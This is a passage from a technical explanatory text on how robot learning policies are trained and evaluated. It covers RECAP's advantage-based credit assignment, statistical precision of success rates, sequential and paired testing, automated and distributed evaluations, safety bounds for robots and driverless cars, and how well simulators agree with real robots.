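The company's technical paper, *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), uses this idea in a training method called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", where RL is reinforcement learning. The robot attempts a task many times, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct it. People then label each attempt as a success or failure.

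Each step before the last has a reward of -1. The last step has a reward of 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large negative reward if it failed. Rewards are not discounted, so the return of a successful attempt is minus the number of steps before the last. A neural network learns to predict the return from the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction, using the Monte Carlo approach.

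The advantage of an action is how much better things went over the next N steps than the value function had predicted:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(N steps later) − V(now)

Amin and colleagues use N = 50 when they train on a robot's own attempts. Suppose that after the grasp, a successful attempt has a return of −1,000 and a failed one −5,000. A straight grasp leads to failure 10% of the time and a crooked one 70%. The value after a straight grasp is then 0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × (−5,000) = −1,400, and after a crooked one it is −3,800. If the robot grasps straight three times in four, the average is −2,000, so the value 50 steps earlier is −2,050. The advantages are

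straight: −50 − 1,400 + 2,050 = +600

crooked: −50 − 3,800 + 2,050 = −1,800

These numbers reflect what usually follows each grasp, not how a particular attempt ends. The crooked grasp gets −1,800 even in the 30% of cases where the robot still succeeds, and the straight grasp gets +600 even when the attempt fails. The numbers therefore come much closer than the success label to measuring whether the action was well chosen.

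The calculation can attribute a failed insertion to an earlier crooked grasp only if the value function's prediction drops almost immediately after the grasp. The robot's arms receive 50 commands a second, so if each command is a step, the calculation's 50 steps cover only one second. If the cameras can't see the angle of the grasp, the prediction won't drop until the insertion goes wrong, and the calculation will attribute the failure to the insertion.

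RECAP then labels each action as having a positive or negative advantage and trains the policy on all the actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, this input is always "positive", which steers the policy towards the better actions. The label is relative, because the researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the new data counts as positive, or only about 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts. They also label every human correction as positive, which assumes that the operators always correct the robot well.

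Amin and colleagues compared the final model with the same model trained on demonstrations but not on its own attempts. The final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and its failure rate was about half as high. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. In a narrower test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which the earlier model often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

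Human raters also decided what counted as success in the evaluation, so the results may not reflect problems the raters missed. For espresso, the robot had to complete every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake such as a spill. A box counted as a success if the robot assembled and stacked it in under 600 seconds, and the label wouldn't change if a flap came loose in a lorry the next day. Most of the remaining box failures were timeouts. Those failure labels are right if the factory really has a 600-second deadline. Otherwise, they introduce truncation bias into both the value function and the success rate.

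Wang and colleagues tested their version of RECAP's value function (the Monte Carlo row), and it did poorly on successful attempts. This is only weak evidence against RECAP, because they trained a small network on at most 200 attempts, whereas Amin and colleagues started from a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

### Whether assigning credit helps

Amin and colleagues also tried two other ways of training a policy with the same data, and both did much worse. But those methods used estimates of advantage too, so the comparison doesn't show how much credit assignment contributed.

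*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella et al., 2026) comes closer to testing this, though only in simulation. A simulated arm picked up household objects. One method copied every action from successful attempts, while two others learned the action value Q and used it to judge individual actions. When the researchers trained on many tasks at once, choosing the best of 32 proposed actions by Q beat copying by 15 to 21 percentage points on those tasks. Training the policy itself to produce actions with high Q beat copying by 43 to 50 points.

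These methods differ in more than how they assign credit, so credit assignment may not explain the whole gap. On another benchmark, with more varied tasks, choosing by Q beat copying when the researchers trained on one task, but copying did better when they trained on many. With 64 tasks, choosing by Q barely improved on the starting policy. Korniak and colleagues also found that Q worked well only with a suitable network and training target.

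### Recoveries that hide mistakes

A success label can hide a mistake that the robot later repaired. In one attempt that Wang and colleagues describe, the bowl slips out of the gripper, and the robot picks it up again and finishes the task. Anyone who copies successful attempts would copy the grasp that dropped the bowl. The liveness value rises sharply when the bowl falls, so it records the setback even though the attempt succeeds.

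In another attempt, the arm grips the nut off-centre, which usually leads to failure. The value function predicts failure, but the nut happens to shift into a proper grip when it touches the peg, and the attempt succeeds. Wang and colleagues call the prediction a false positive, which lowers the method's score. But if off-centre grips usually fail, the prediction was a reasonable assessment of the grip, just as a rim grip is a poor choice even when the cup lands upright. Their measure therefore penalises a value function for predicting the wrong outcome even when its assessment of the action is correct.

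Human help can also hide mistakes. Suppose an operator rescues half of the crooked portafilter grasps that would have failed, and the raters label those attempts as successes. The failure rate after a crooked grasp falls from 70% to 35%, and its value rises from −3,800 to −2,400. The value before the grasp also rises, to −1,700, so the crooked grasp's advantage is −50 − 2,400 + 1,700 = −750, compared with −1,800 without the rescues. The grasp is no better, but it looks less than half as bad. The value function will therefore overestimate crooked grasps when the robot works without an operator.

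### When discounting reverses a ranking

Discounting is a common way to make a policy finish sooner, but it can also make an unreliable policy look better than a reliable one. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 when it completes a task and nothing otherwise. One policy succeeds 90% of the time, always at step 300. Another succeeds 50% of the time, always at step 200. With γ = 0.99, the reward at step 300 has a weight of 0.99²⁹⁹, because the first step's reward isn't discounted. The expected returns are

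reliable policy: 0.9 × 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.045

fast policy: 0.5 × 0.99¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.068

The policy that fails half the time scores about 50% higher. The ranking depends entirely on γ.

| Discount factor | Reliable policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.068 |
| 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The two policies tie when γ is about 0.994. The liveness value has the same property if the engineer uses it to compare policies without correcting for time-outs. Lower values are better, so at γ = 0.993 the fast policy, with a value of 0.75, ranks ahead of the reliable one, with 0.78.

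The discount factor γ can be read as the probability that a run continues after each step. With a γ of 0.99, a robot would have only about a 5% chance of reaching step 300, and few laboratories are dangerous enough to justify that figure. The effect of discounting also depends on how often the robot acts. At 50 steps a second, the same γ halves the weight of a reward every 1.4 seconds, so a success after three minutes of making espresso would have almost no weight.

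RECAP avoids this by subtracting 1 point per step and not discounting, but its designers still have to decide how much speed matters relative to success. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones and the penalty for failure is C, the reliable policy's return is about −300 − 0.1C and the fast policy's is about −200 − 0.5C. The two tie when C is 250 points. With any smaller penalty, the fast policy scores higher even though it fails half the time.

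## Repeated trials on real robots and vehicles

The comparison between the reliable policy and the fast one took their success rates as given. To estimate such a rate on a real robot, an engineer has to run the policy many times and count the successes. A single outcome is ambiguous, but repeated trials measure how often the policy succeeds under the conditions she tested. They don't show that any particular action was correct, since a badly chosen grasp can still end well.

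The conditions of the trials matter as much as the number of trials. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) compared two shirt-folding policies, running each five times from each of five starting arrangements. The overall success rates were 72% and 80%, but both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. An engineer who tested one policy on the easy arrangements and the other on the hard ones would have wrongly concluded that the first was much better.

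### How precise a success rate is

Suppose a policy succeeds in s of n independent trials, so that its observed success rate is p = s/n. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for its true rate is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

The interval is widest when p is one half. With 100 trials, the half-width is then 1.96 × √(0.25/100) = 0.098, or about ten percentage points either way. If an engineer repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

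The formula fails when all of a policy's trials succeed or all fail, because the half-width becomes zero. Twenty successes in 20 trials don't prove that a policy never fails, and Gao and colleagues give an exact lower limit of 83.2% for its success rate. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of robots with multi-fingered hands, uses the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100% and keeps a reasonable width even in these cases. The table gives Wilson intervals for a policy that succeeds in half of its trials.

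| Trials | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 20 | 30% to 70% |
| 50 | 37% to 63% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% |

Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many trials, and few researchers run even 100. Of the papers Abuelsamen surveyed, 39 stated the number of real trials used to calculate each reported rate, most commonly ten. Another 19 described experiments on real robots without giving a count. Benchmarks can also have few trials per task. *XPolicyLab* (2026) describes a physical test with 18 tasks and ten trials per task. Pooling all 180 trials gives a margin of about seven percentage points on a policy's average across tasks, but the result for any one task remains very uncertain.

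### Comparing two policies

Engineers usually want to know which of two policies is better, and that takes more trials than measuring the success rate of one. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give an example in which two robot arms flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. One policy for controlling the arms succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). Assuming beforehand that every success rate was equally likely, they calculated an 11% probability that the second policy was actually better. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, that probability would fall below one in 10,000.

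Smaller differences in success rate are much harder to detect. According to Gao and colleagues, telling a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 independent trials of each. That many trials gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and, if the policies are equally good, at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that one is better.

Pairing the trials can reduce the number needed. The engineer puts the cup in one position, runs both policies from it, then moves the cup and repeats. The comparison depends only on the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs are enough to detect a 20-point gap in success rates if the policies disagree in 30% of pairs. Without pairing, each policy would need roughly 95 trials if the true rates were 40% and 60%. The 30% is an assumption, though, because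 robotics papers don't report how often policies disagree.

Alternating the policies also protects against changes that nobody notices. Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested one of the shirt-folding policies after reorganising their laboratory, using four of the original starting arrangements. The policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 earlier trials from those arrangements, but it failed all eight new ones. If its true success rate were still 65%, eight straight failures would happen in about one in 4,400 such tests. If they had tested a new policy only after the reorganisation and compared it with the old policy's earlier score, they would have blamed the new policy for the effect of the reorganisation.

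### Stopping early

An engineer who plans 100 trials may feel sure of the answer after 30. If she runs an ordinary 5% significance test after every trial and stops at the first positive result, her chance of a false positive rises well above 5%, because each test is another opportunity for one. If she kept testing two equally good policies this way, she would eventually find a "significant" difference.

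Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose one called N-SCORE, which tests whether a new policy is better than an old one:

1. The engineer sets an evidence score X to 1. She chooses a maximum number of rounds and a false-alarm rate α, such as 5%.
2. Before each round, the method chooses a stake ξ between 0 and 1, using only the results of earlier rounds.
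3. She runs each policy once and scores both attempts from 0 to 1. She then multiplies X by 1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score).
4. If X reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%, she stops and concludes that the new policy is better. If she reaches the maximum first, she stops without a conclusion.

Suppose the stake stays at 0.5 and the scores are 1 for success and 0 for failure. A round in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, and one in which only the old policy succeeds multiplies it by 0.5. X doesn't change when the outcomes match. Eight wins for the new policy with no losses bring X to 25.6, which is enough to stop. In practice, the method adjusts the stake as results come in, so that X grows as fast as the evidence allows.

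If the new policy is no better than the old one, the multiplier averages at most 1, so X behaves like the money of a gambler with no advantage. If he starts with $1 and can't go into debt, he has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long he plays. The engineer can therefore check X after every round without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

This guarantee limits the probability of declaring the new policy better when it isn't. A theorem in the paper misstates it as a limit on the probability that the new policy is no better once the test has declared it better. These two probabilities can differ a lot. Suppose that only ten of every 100 new policies are real improvements and the test detects eight of them. It could also declare up to 4.5 of the other 90 better, so as many as 36% of the declared improvements could be false.

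### Why graded progress helps

A score between 0 and 1 can give partial credit for a task. Suppose both policies fail to serve the pancake, but the new one completes 80% of the steps and the old one 30%. A pass-or-fail score would leave X unchanged, but the graded score, with a stake of 0.5, multiplies X by 1.25. Graded scoring therefore provides evidence from many rounds that would be uninformative under pass-or-fail scoring.

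Snyder and colleagues measured the benefit by replaying results from Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025), *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. Toyota had run 50 real trials per policy on each of five long tasks. The table shows how many trials of each policy a sequential test would have needed. The pass-or-fail column uses STEP, the most efficient existing test for such scores, and the graded column uses N-SCORE with six to eight levels of partial credit.

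| Task on the real robot | Pass or fail | Graded progress |
|---|---|---|
| Set up breakfast | 15 | 12 |
| Clear a counter | 23 | 16 |
| Cut an apple | undecided after 50 | 29 |
| Clean up litter | undecided after 50 | 36 |
| Install a bicycle rotor | undecided after 50 | undecided after 50 |
| Total attempts, both policies | 376 | 286 |

Stopping early saved about 25% of the full design's 500 attempts with pass-or-fail scores and 43% with graded ones. On five simulated tasks, it saved 36% and 70% of the full design's 2,000 attempts. Most of the extra saving seems to come from the graded scores rather than N-SCORE itself, because an older sequential test given the same graded scores needed only 260 attempts on the real robot and 604 in simulation. N-SCORE did show an advantage on other data, such as continuous scores with high variance.

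But a graded test can rank a policy that never finishes a task above one that usually does. A policy that completes 80% of the task in every trial scores 0.8 on average, while one that finishes in 70% of trials and does nothing in the rest scores 0.7. Kress-Gazit and colleagues saw a milder case, in which a third pancake policy picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 trials but succeeded overall in only four. Its partial scores help an engineer decide what to fix, but a user would care about the four successes. Graded progress is a proxy reward, so it can misrank two policies for the same reasons as any other proxy.

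Both kinds of test also assume that rounds are independent and that conditions stay the same. That assumption fails when a robot does several jobs in a row without anyone tidying up in between. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks, warns that each job then depends on what earlier jobs left behind, so counting jobs as separate trials would understate the uncertainty. Suppose an engineer records 100 jobs in ten runs of ten, and the outcomes of any two jobs in the same run have a correlation of 0.2. Her 100 jobs contain about as much information as 36 independent ones (100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)).

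### Choosing which conditions to test

Engineers can also run fewer trials by choosing the conditions more carefully. This helps most when they want to know where a policy fails, not only how often.

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, studied a robot arm on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot and putting a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid and used three table heights and three camera positions. They tested every arrangement the arm could reach, which came to 804 for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the third. At about a minute each, the 2,331 trials took roughly 39 hours.

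With the full results, they could check how well a tester limited to 100 trials would have done. In their method, the tester starts with 30 arrangements chosen at random. A statistical model learns from these results, then predicts a score for every untested arrangement and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The tester runs the arrangement expected to be most informative, updates the model, and repeats. If the model already predicts with little uncertainty that the arm will reach a cup in the near left corner, the tester doesn't run a trial there.

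The researchers compared the active method with choosing all 100 arrangements at random. The active method typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. Its results were also more consistent from one run to the next, which matters to an engineer who can do the evaluation only once.

Liao and colleagues describe random testing as a strong baseline. The savings come from replaying results they already had. They tested each arrangement once and assumed, based only on informal observation, that the policy would behave the same way if they tried it again. A policy that succeeds half the time from the same starting position would probably be harder to map. The tester also can't use the average of the chosen trials as the policy's success rate, because the method deliberately picks unusual arrangements. She has to average the model's predictions over all arrangements,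 so the estimate depends on how accurate the model is.

Their results also show why a claim that a policy is robust needs a stated range. Performance depended most on the object's position, less on the camera and least on the table's height. But the unfamiliar table height was only an inch from a familiar one, while the unfamiliar object positions were about six inches from familiar ones. A larger change in height might have reversed the order.

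### Three ways to organise the trials

People reset the scene, start the policy and judge the result, and they can introduce bias at each step. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a robot that correctly poured ice from a cup into a sink, hesitated, and then tipped the cup over as it put it down. Of three team members who watched, two considered the attempt a failure and one a success. An evaluator who knows which policy is the new one could easily judge such cases in its favour. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore recommend writing detailed success criteria in advance, having someone who didn't write them do the scoring, and hiding which policy is running.

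Three large evaluations have dealt with these problems differently.

| | Toyota study | RoboArena | AutoEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | researchers, in advance | each evaluator, freely | five fixed tasks |
| Scoring | people, with a checklist | people, by comparing two policies | a trained model |
| Real attempts | 1,800 | 4,284 | 50 per policy and task |
| Result | success rates and task progress | a ranking | success rates |

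The Toyota study is the closest to a controlled experiment. The researchers tested whether training a policy on many tasks first makes it better at each one. They used about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and ran 50 real attempts for each combination of task, policy and condition, in random order and without telling the evaluators which policy was running. They made the tasks difficult, aiming for success rates around 50%, because two policies that both succeed 98% of the time are hard to tell apart. Policies trained on many tasks and then on the task in question did better overall than policies trained on one task alone. The evidence was weaker for individual tasks. Under normal conditions, the difference was statistically clear in two of the three familiar tasks tested on real robots.

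Careful trials can't correct a mistake made before they began. After finishing the evaluation, the Toyota team found an error in how they had scaled the data for the broad training, so the results for some of their policies may understate how well the method works. Their intervals also apply only to the particular policies they trained. Training again with the same data and a different random start would have produced a somewhat different policy, and 50 attempts with the first one don't measure how different. An engineer who wants to compare training methods, not just two finished policies, has to train several policies with each method.

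In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) accepted less control over test conditions so that they could test policies on more varied scenes and tasks. They recruited evaluators at seven universities that had the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator arranges any scene, writes any instruction, and receives two unidentified policies from a central server. She runs one after the other from closely matched starting positions, gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, says which she preferred, and explains why. Neither she nor the policies' developers control the pairing, so it is hard for one laboratory to favour its own policy.

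To turn preferences into a ranking, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a strength θ and sets

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

A policy whose strength is 1 higher than another's should therefore win about 73% of their comparisons. Atreya and colleagues found this too simple for robots, because a task that is too hard for both policies produces nearly random preferences. They added terms for how difficult each kind of task is and how well each policy suits it.

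RoboArena collected 612 paired comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the five policies not being compared on every task, bringing the total to 4,284 attempts. RoboArena then ranked the policies by average progress over all these attempts. The ranking from paired preferences agreed with this fuller ranking better than did a conventional test that gave each policy 44 attempts on 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. However, the check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the fuller ranking came from the same scenes and evaluators, while the conventional test used different ones.

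An engineer also can't tell from a ranking whether the best policy is good enough to use. Preferences may reflect style, since evaluators often gave two attempts the same progress score but preferred the one in which the robot moved more swiftly or confidently. The evaluators chose the scenes, so nobody knows which real-world mix of tasks the ranking represents, and it is difficult to isolate the effect of one change, such as moving a camera. Abuelsamen criticises the paper for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

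### Robots that test themselves

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) automates almost all the work of testing robot policies. One model, trained on about 1,000 example images, recognises success, and another, trained on about 100 demonstrations, resets the scene after each attempt. If the reset keeps failing or an object falls off the table, the system calls a person. Over 24 hours, one station completed about 850 attempts and needed help three times. With 50 attempts per policy and task, its scores correlated at 0.94 with those from tests run by people.

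Zhou and colleagues evaluated one policy nine times in a row on opening a drawer, with 50 attempts each time. The first seven scores stayed within about ten points of their average, which is no more variation than chance would produce with 50 attempts. After about eight hours, the scores fell, apparently because the arm's motors had overheated. The researchers now pause for 20 minutes every six hours. Without the pauses, a policy could score lower just because it was tested when the motors were hot, as can also happen when the gripper pads are worn.

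Automatic testing also introduces errors. Zhou and colleagues looked closely at 50 attempts to put a toy eggplant in a sink and found three false successes that followed failed resets. That error of six percentage points is large compared with many of the differences researchers report.

The treatment of motor failures may matter more. When an arm hit the scene so hard that a motor shut down, the system restarted the motor and reran the trial, and the interrupted attempt didn't count toward the final score. Excluding these attempts makes sense if the hardware is at fault, but many of the failures came from rough contact caused by the policy's own motions. The more interruptions a policy causes, the more this exclusion inflates its success rate. Suppose a policy needs 60 attempts to produce 50 uninterrupted ones, and 40 of those succeed. Its reported success rate is 80%, but if the policy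 caused all ten interruptions, the rate is 67%.

*RoboColosseum* (2026) extends distributed testing to several types of robot. *ScaleEvals* (2026) drops resets and lets the robot keep handling the same objects, which acrylic barriers hold within reach. Each policy starts from the same scene and gets the same amount of time. After the first few minutes, however, each policy has to work from wherever it left the objects, so a clumsy policy may get harder starting positions than a tidy one. That is reasonable if the real job has no resets either, but it makes a success rate harder to compare with one from trials with resets.

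### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Estimating a success rate to within ten percentage points may be enough to choose between two ways to shelve cups. That is far too imprecise when a failure could cause serious harm, and in those cases the engineer often has no failures to count.

Suppose an arm has never injured anyone in n independent trials. If its true chance of causing an injury on each trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make the clean record only 5% likely. For large n, this is approximately

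p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred trials without an injury are therefore compatible with an injury rate as high as 3%, and 300 trials with a rate of 1%. Even a station that ran 850 attempts a day without incident could rule out only rates above about 0.35% after the first day. If one injury does occur, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so an engineer who needed 300 clean trials to claim a rate below 1% would now need about 474 in total.

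The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. A robot arm behind a laboratory barrier could complete a million trials without hurting anyone, but this would show very little about its safety in a kitchen where children reach across the counter. Rare harm often comes from unusual situations, which laboratory tests are likely to leave out.

### Counting driverless miles

The same arithmetic applies to cars, with miles in place of trials. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), when the US had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill people no more often than that, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years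 to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take billions of miles.

Their conclusion that developers couldn't prove safety by test driving alone was reasonable for the fleets of 2016, but fleets have since grown. By October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering two million miles a week, a rate at which 275 million miles takes about two years and eight months. Waymo's public total for driving without a human behind the wheel had reached 127 million miles by September 2025. Even with no deaths, that distance would leave an upper bound of about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the human average. That is too few miles for a count of deaths to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers, but the high bound isn't evidence that they are less safe.

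Less severe crashes are more common, so researchers can compare them sooner. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published by a team at Waymo in 2025, reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Such percentages can rest on small counts. If human drivers would have had 13 serious crashes and the cars had two, the reduction would be 85%, but the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 98%. That would still be good evidence of an improvement, but not of its exact size.

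Crash rates are harder to measure for human drivers than for driverless cars. Companies have to report even minor contacts involving their driverless cars, whereas people often don't call the police after a small crash. NHTSA has estimated that about a third of injury crashes are missing from police records. Researchers can correct for this by raising the human rate by about half, but the correction is an estimate. If a company claims an 80% reduction after making the correction, the reduction would still be about 70% without it, so a gap this large doesn't depend on the exact figure. A claimed reduction of 20% would disappear without the correction.

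Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, has also objected to using the average human driver as a standard. The average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. If sober drivers in recent cars crash half as often as the average, a driverless car with 80% fewer crashes than average has only 60% fewer than those drivers. The right comparison depends on the decision. A city that wants fewer injuries should compare robotaxis with the drivers they will replace, while a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi home should compare it with her own driving.

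A fleet's total mileage also combines miles driven by different software versions. Waymo changed its software after its cars passed stopped school buses, and companies update their cars for many smaller reasons. A fleet is unlikely to drive 275 million miles under one unchanged policy, so anyone who uses the total assumes that no update made rare crashes more likely.

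## Testing policies in physics simulators

Real trials are slow, and an engineer can never repeat one exactly. A physics simulator is a program that calculates, in small time steps, how a robot and the objects around it move and make contact, and renders the images the robot's cameras would capture. With a simulator, the engineer can run thousands of attempts overnight, return to any moment of an attempt to try a different action, and read the full state of the simulated world. But she learns about the real robot only if the results also hold for it, and they often don't.

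### Restoring a state and reading it

Suppose a simulated arm grips a cup by the rim and the cup falls. The engineer reloads the state from just before the grip and has the arm grip the cup's body instead. If she also keeps the simulator's and the policy's random numbers the same, she sees both potential outcomes of the same attempt. From real trials, she could say only that the body grip would have saved a cup that fell from a rim grip with a probability between 75% and 100%. If she replays 1,000 failed rim grips in the simulator and the body grip saves 850 of the cups, she can put that probability at 85%, but only for simulated cups.

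Developers already use saved states to produce training data. *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the robotics company X Square Robot, describes a simulated benchmark whose software saves the scene after each completed step of a task. If a later step fails while the software is generating a demonstration, it reloads the last good scene and tries another grasp or path.

Scoring that reads a simulator's full state doesn't depend on sensors. The depth of a simulated peg is a number in the computer's memory, so a peg that jams two millimetres short can't be mistaken for a fully seated one. X Square Robot's scoring program reads such numbers directly, while the policy receives only what a real robot's sensors would provide.

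People still have to decide what the program should score. In X2Real, a step counts only once the steps it depends on are complete, which guards against the kind of early success that let a policy score 2.5% by doing nothing. But a completed step stays completed, as in the liveness method. An attempt can therefore still count as a success after the arm has knocked a cup back off its plate, unless the designers have added a failure condition for that.

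### What has to match

Contact is probably the hardest part of the physics to simulate. A finger can push an object but not pull it, and the equations of motion change form every time a contact begins or ends. Abuelsamen gives the example of a rod sliding on rough ground, for which the equations have no consistent solution in some positions and several in others. Simulators therefore solve contact approximately, and solid bodies can end up overlapping. How far they overlap depends on how soft the developers have made the contacts. A millimetre of overlap hardly matters when a gripper lifts a cup, but it could let a simulated peg slide into a hole where a real one would jam.

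Simulated images can also cause errors, because a missing shadow or a small change in lighting that a person may not notice can alter what a policy does. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *PolaRiS*, a system that turns videos of real scenes into simulations. They ran policies with real dynamics and simulated images, and concluded that the images were the main source of error.

Gao and colleagues point out that the world keeps changing while a robot senses and computes, so a well-chosen target can be out of date by the time the arm moves. Simulators, however, usually pause the simulated world while the policy computes. If a policy takes 0.2 seconds to choose an action, an object on a conveyor moving at 10 centimetres a second moves two centimetres in reality but stays still in such a simulator.

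The simulated arm also has to respond to commands as the real one does. X Square Robot recorded a real robot's movements, replayed the same commands in the simulator and searched for the controller settings that made the two paths agree most closely. The two paths still differed by millimetres. The company measured similar delays in the real and simulated systems, so it did not correct for them. It acknowledges that the settings that best reproduce a path may not be best for tasks with a lot of contact.

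Finally, the simulated attempts have to start from the situations the robot will meet. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with simulated and real tasks, tested policies on 12 of its simulated tasks, both in a standard scene and with changed backgrounds, lighting, objects and clutter. The table gives average progress scores for two of the policies, where 100 would mean completing every task.

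| Policy | Standard scene | Changed scene |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 21.98 | 1.57 |
| Spatial Forcing | 21.25 | 6.98 |

Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA does slightly better than Spatial Forcing in the standard scene and much worse in the changed ones. If more than about 12% of a robot's work looked like the changed scenes, Spatial Forcing would have the higher average. Even a simulator with perfect physics would give the wrong answer if its developers chose the wrong mix of scenes.

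### Measuring agreement

To check a simulator, researchers run several policies both in simulation and on real robots, then compare the scores. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i, Sᵢ its simulated success rate, and R̄ and S̄ the averages over all N policies. The Pearson correlation coefficient is

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²)

It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and is near 0 when there is no linear relationship.

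The other usual measure is mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each policy, the researchers find the other policies that the simulator places on the wrong side of it and take the largest real difference in success rate among those pairs. The difference is zero if the simulator has every pair in the right order. MMRV is the average over all policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, counting only the policies j that the simulator misorders with i

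The table applies both measures to four policies and two imaginary simulators.

| | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| Policy B | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Policy C | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| Policy D | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Pearson r | | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average error | | 26 points | 6 points |

With rates in percentage points, the products in the numerator add up to 1,637.5 for Simulator Y. The squares add up to 1,875 for the real rates and 1,618.75 for the simulated ones, so r = 1,637.5 / √(1,875 × 1,618.75) = 0.94. Simulator Y misorders only B and C, whose real rates differ by 10 points. The MMRV is therefore (0 + 10 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 5 points, or 0.05.

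Simulator X scores perfectly on both measures even though each success rate it predicts is half the real rate. An engineer who wants the best of the four policies should use X. But if she needs a policy that succeeds at least 70% of the time, X would lead her to reject policy A, which meets that requirement. She could correct X's figures by doubling them, but she would first need real trials to learn that two is the right factor.

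A high correlation doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. Suppose four policies have real success rates of 70%, 68%, 66% and 10%, and a simulator estimates them at 66%, 68%, 70% and 10%. The simulator reverses the order of the top three, but r is still 0.99 because the fourth policy's much lower success rate dominates the calculation. The MMRV is only 0.025, which is reasonable, since choosing the wrong one of the top three lowers the real success rate by at most four percentage points.

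Correlations from only a few policies are also imprecise. If researchers test five policies and find r = 0.83, the usual 95% interval for the correlation in a wider population of similar policies runs from about −0.2 to 0.99.

### SIMPLER

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* that a simulator could predict real results for the general-purpose policies of the time. Their system, SIMPLER, placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated robot and objects. They matched the objects' colours and textures to the real ones. To match the dynamics, they replayed recorded robot motions and tuned the simulated controller until the arm followed the same paths.

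SIMPLER's success rates had an average correlation of 0.924 with real ones. The researchers compared this with a method that needs no simulator. It measures how far a policy's proposed actions differ from those in recorded demonstrations that the policy hasn't trained on, and its correlation was only 0.308. One likely reason is that small errors build up when the policy is in control. Another is that a task usually has more than one good solution, so a policy that grips a cup from the left gets a large error if the demonstrator gripped it from the right.

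A flat photograph works only for a camera that stays still. Most newer general-purpose policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist, whose view changes with every movement, so SIMPLER can't test them.

### Rebuilding a real scene

Simulated benchmarks with hand-built scenes can render a wrist camera's view, but they may not separate good policies from bad ones. Jain and colleagues trained each of their policies further on LIBERO, a popular benchmark of this type, then ran each policy 4,500 times. Nearly all succeeded in 90% to 95% of attempts, although on real robots they ranged from poor to very good. With that many attempts, the margin of error on each rate is below one percentage point, so more attempts wouldn't have helped tell the policies apart.

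PolaRiS starts from the real scene instead:

1. Someone films the scene for two to five minutes, with a printed pattern in view to fix the scale.
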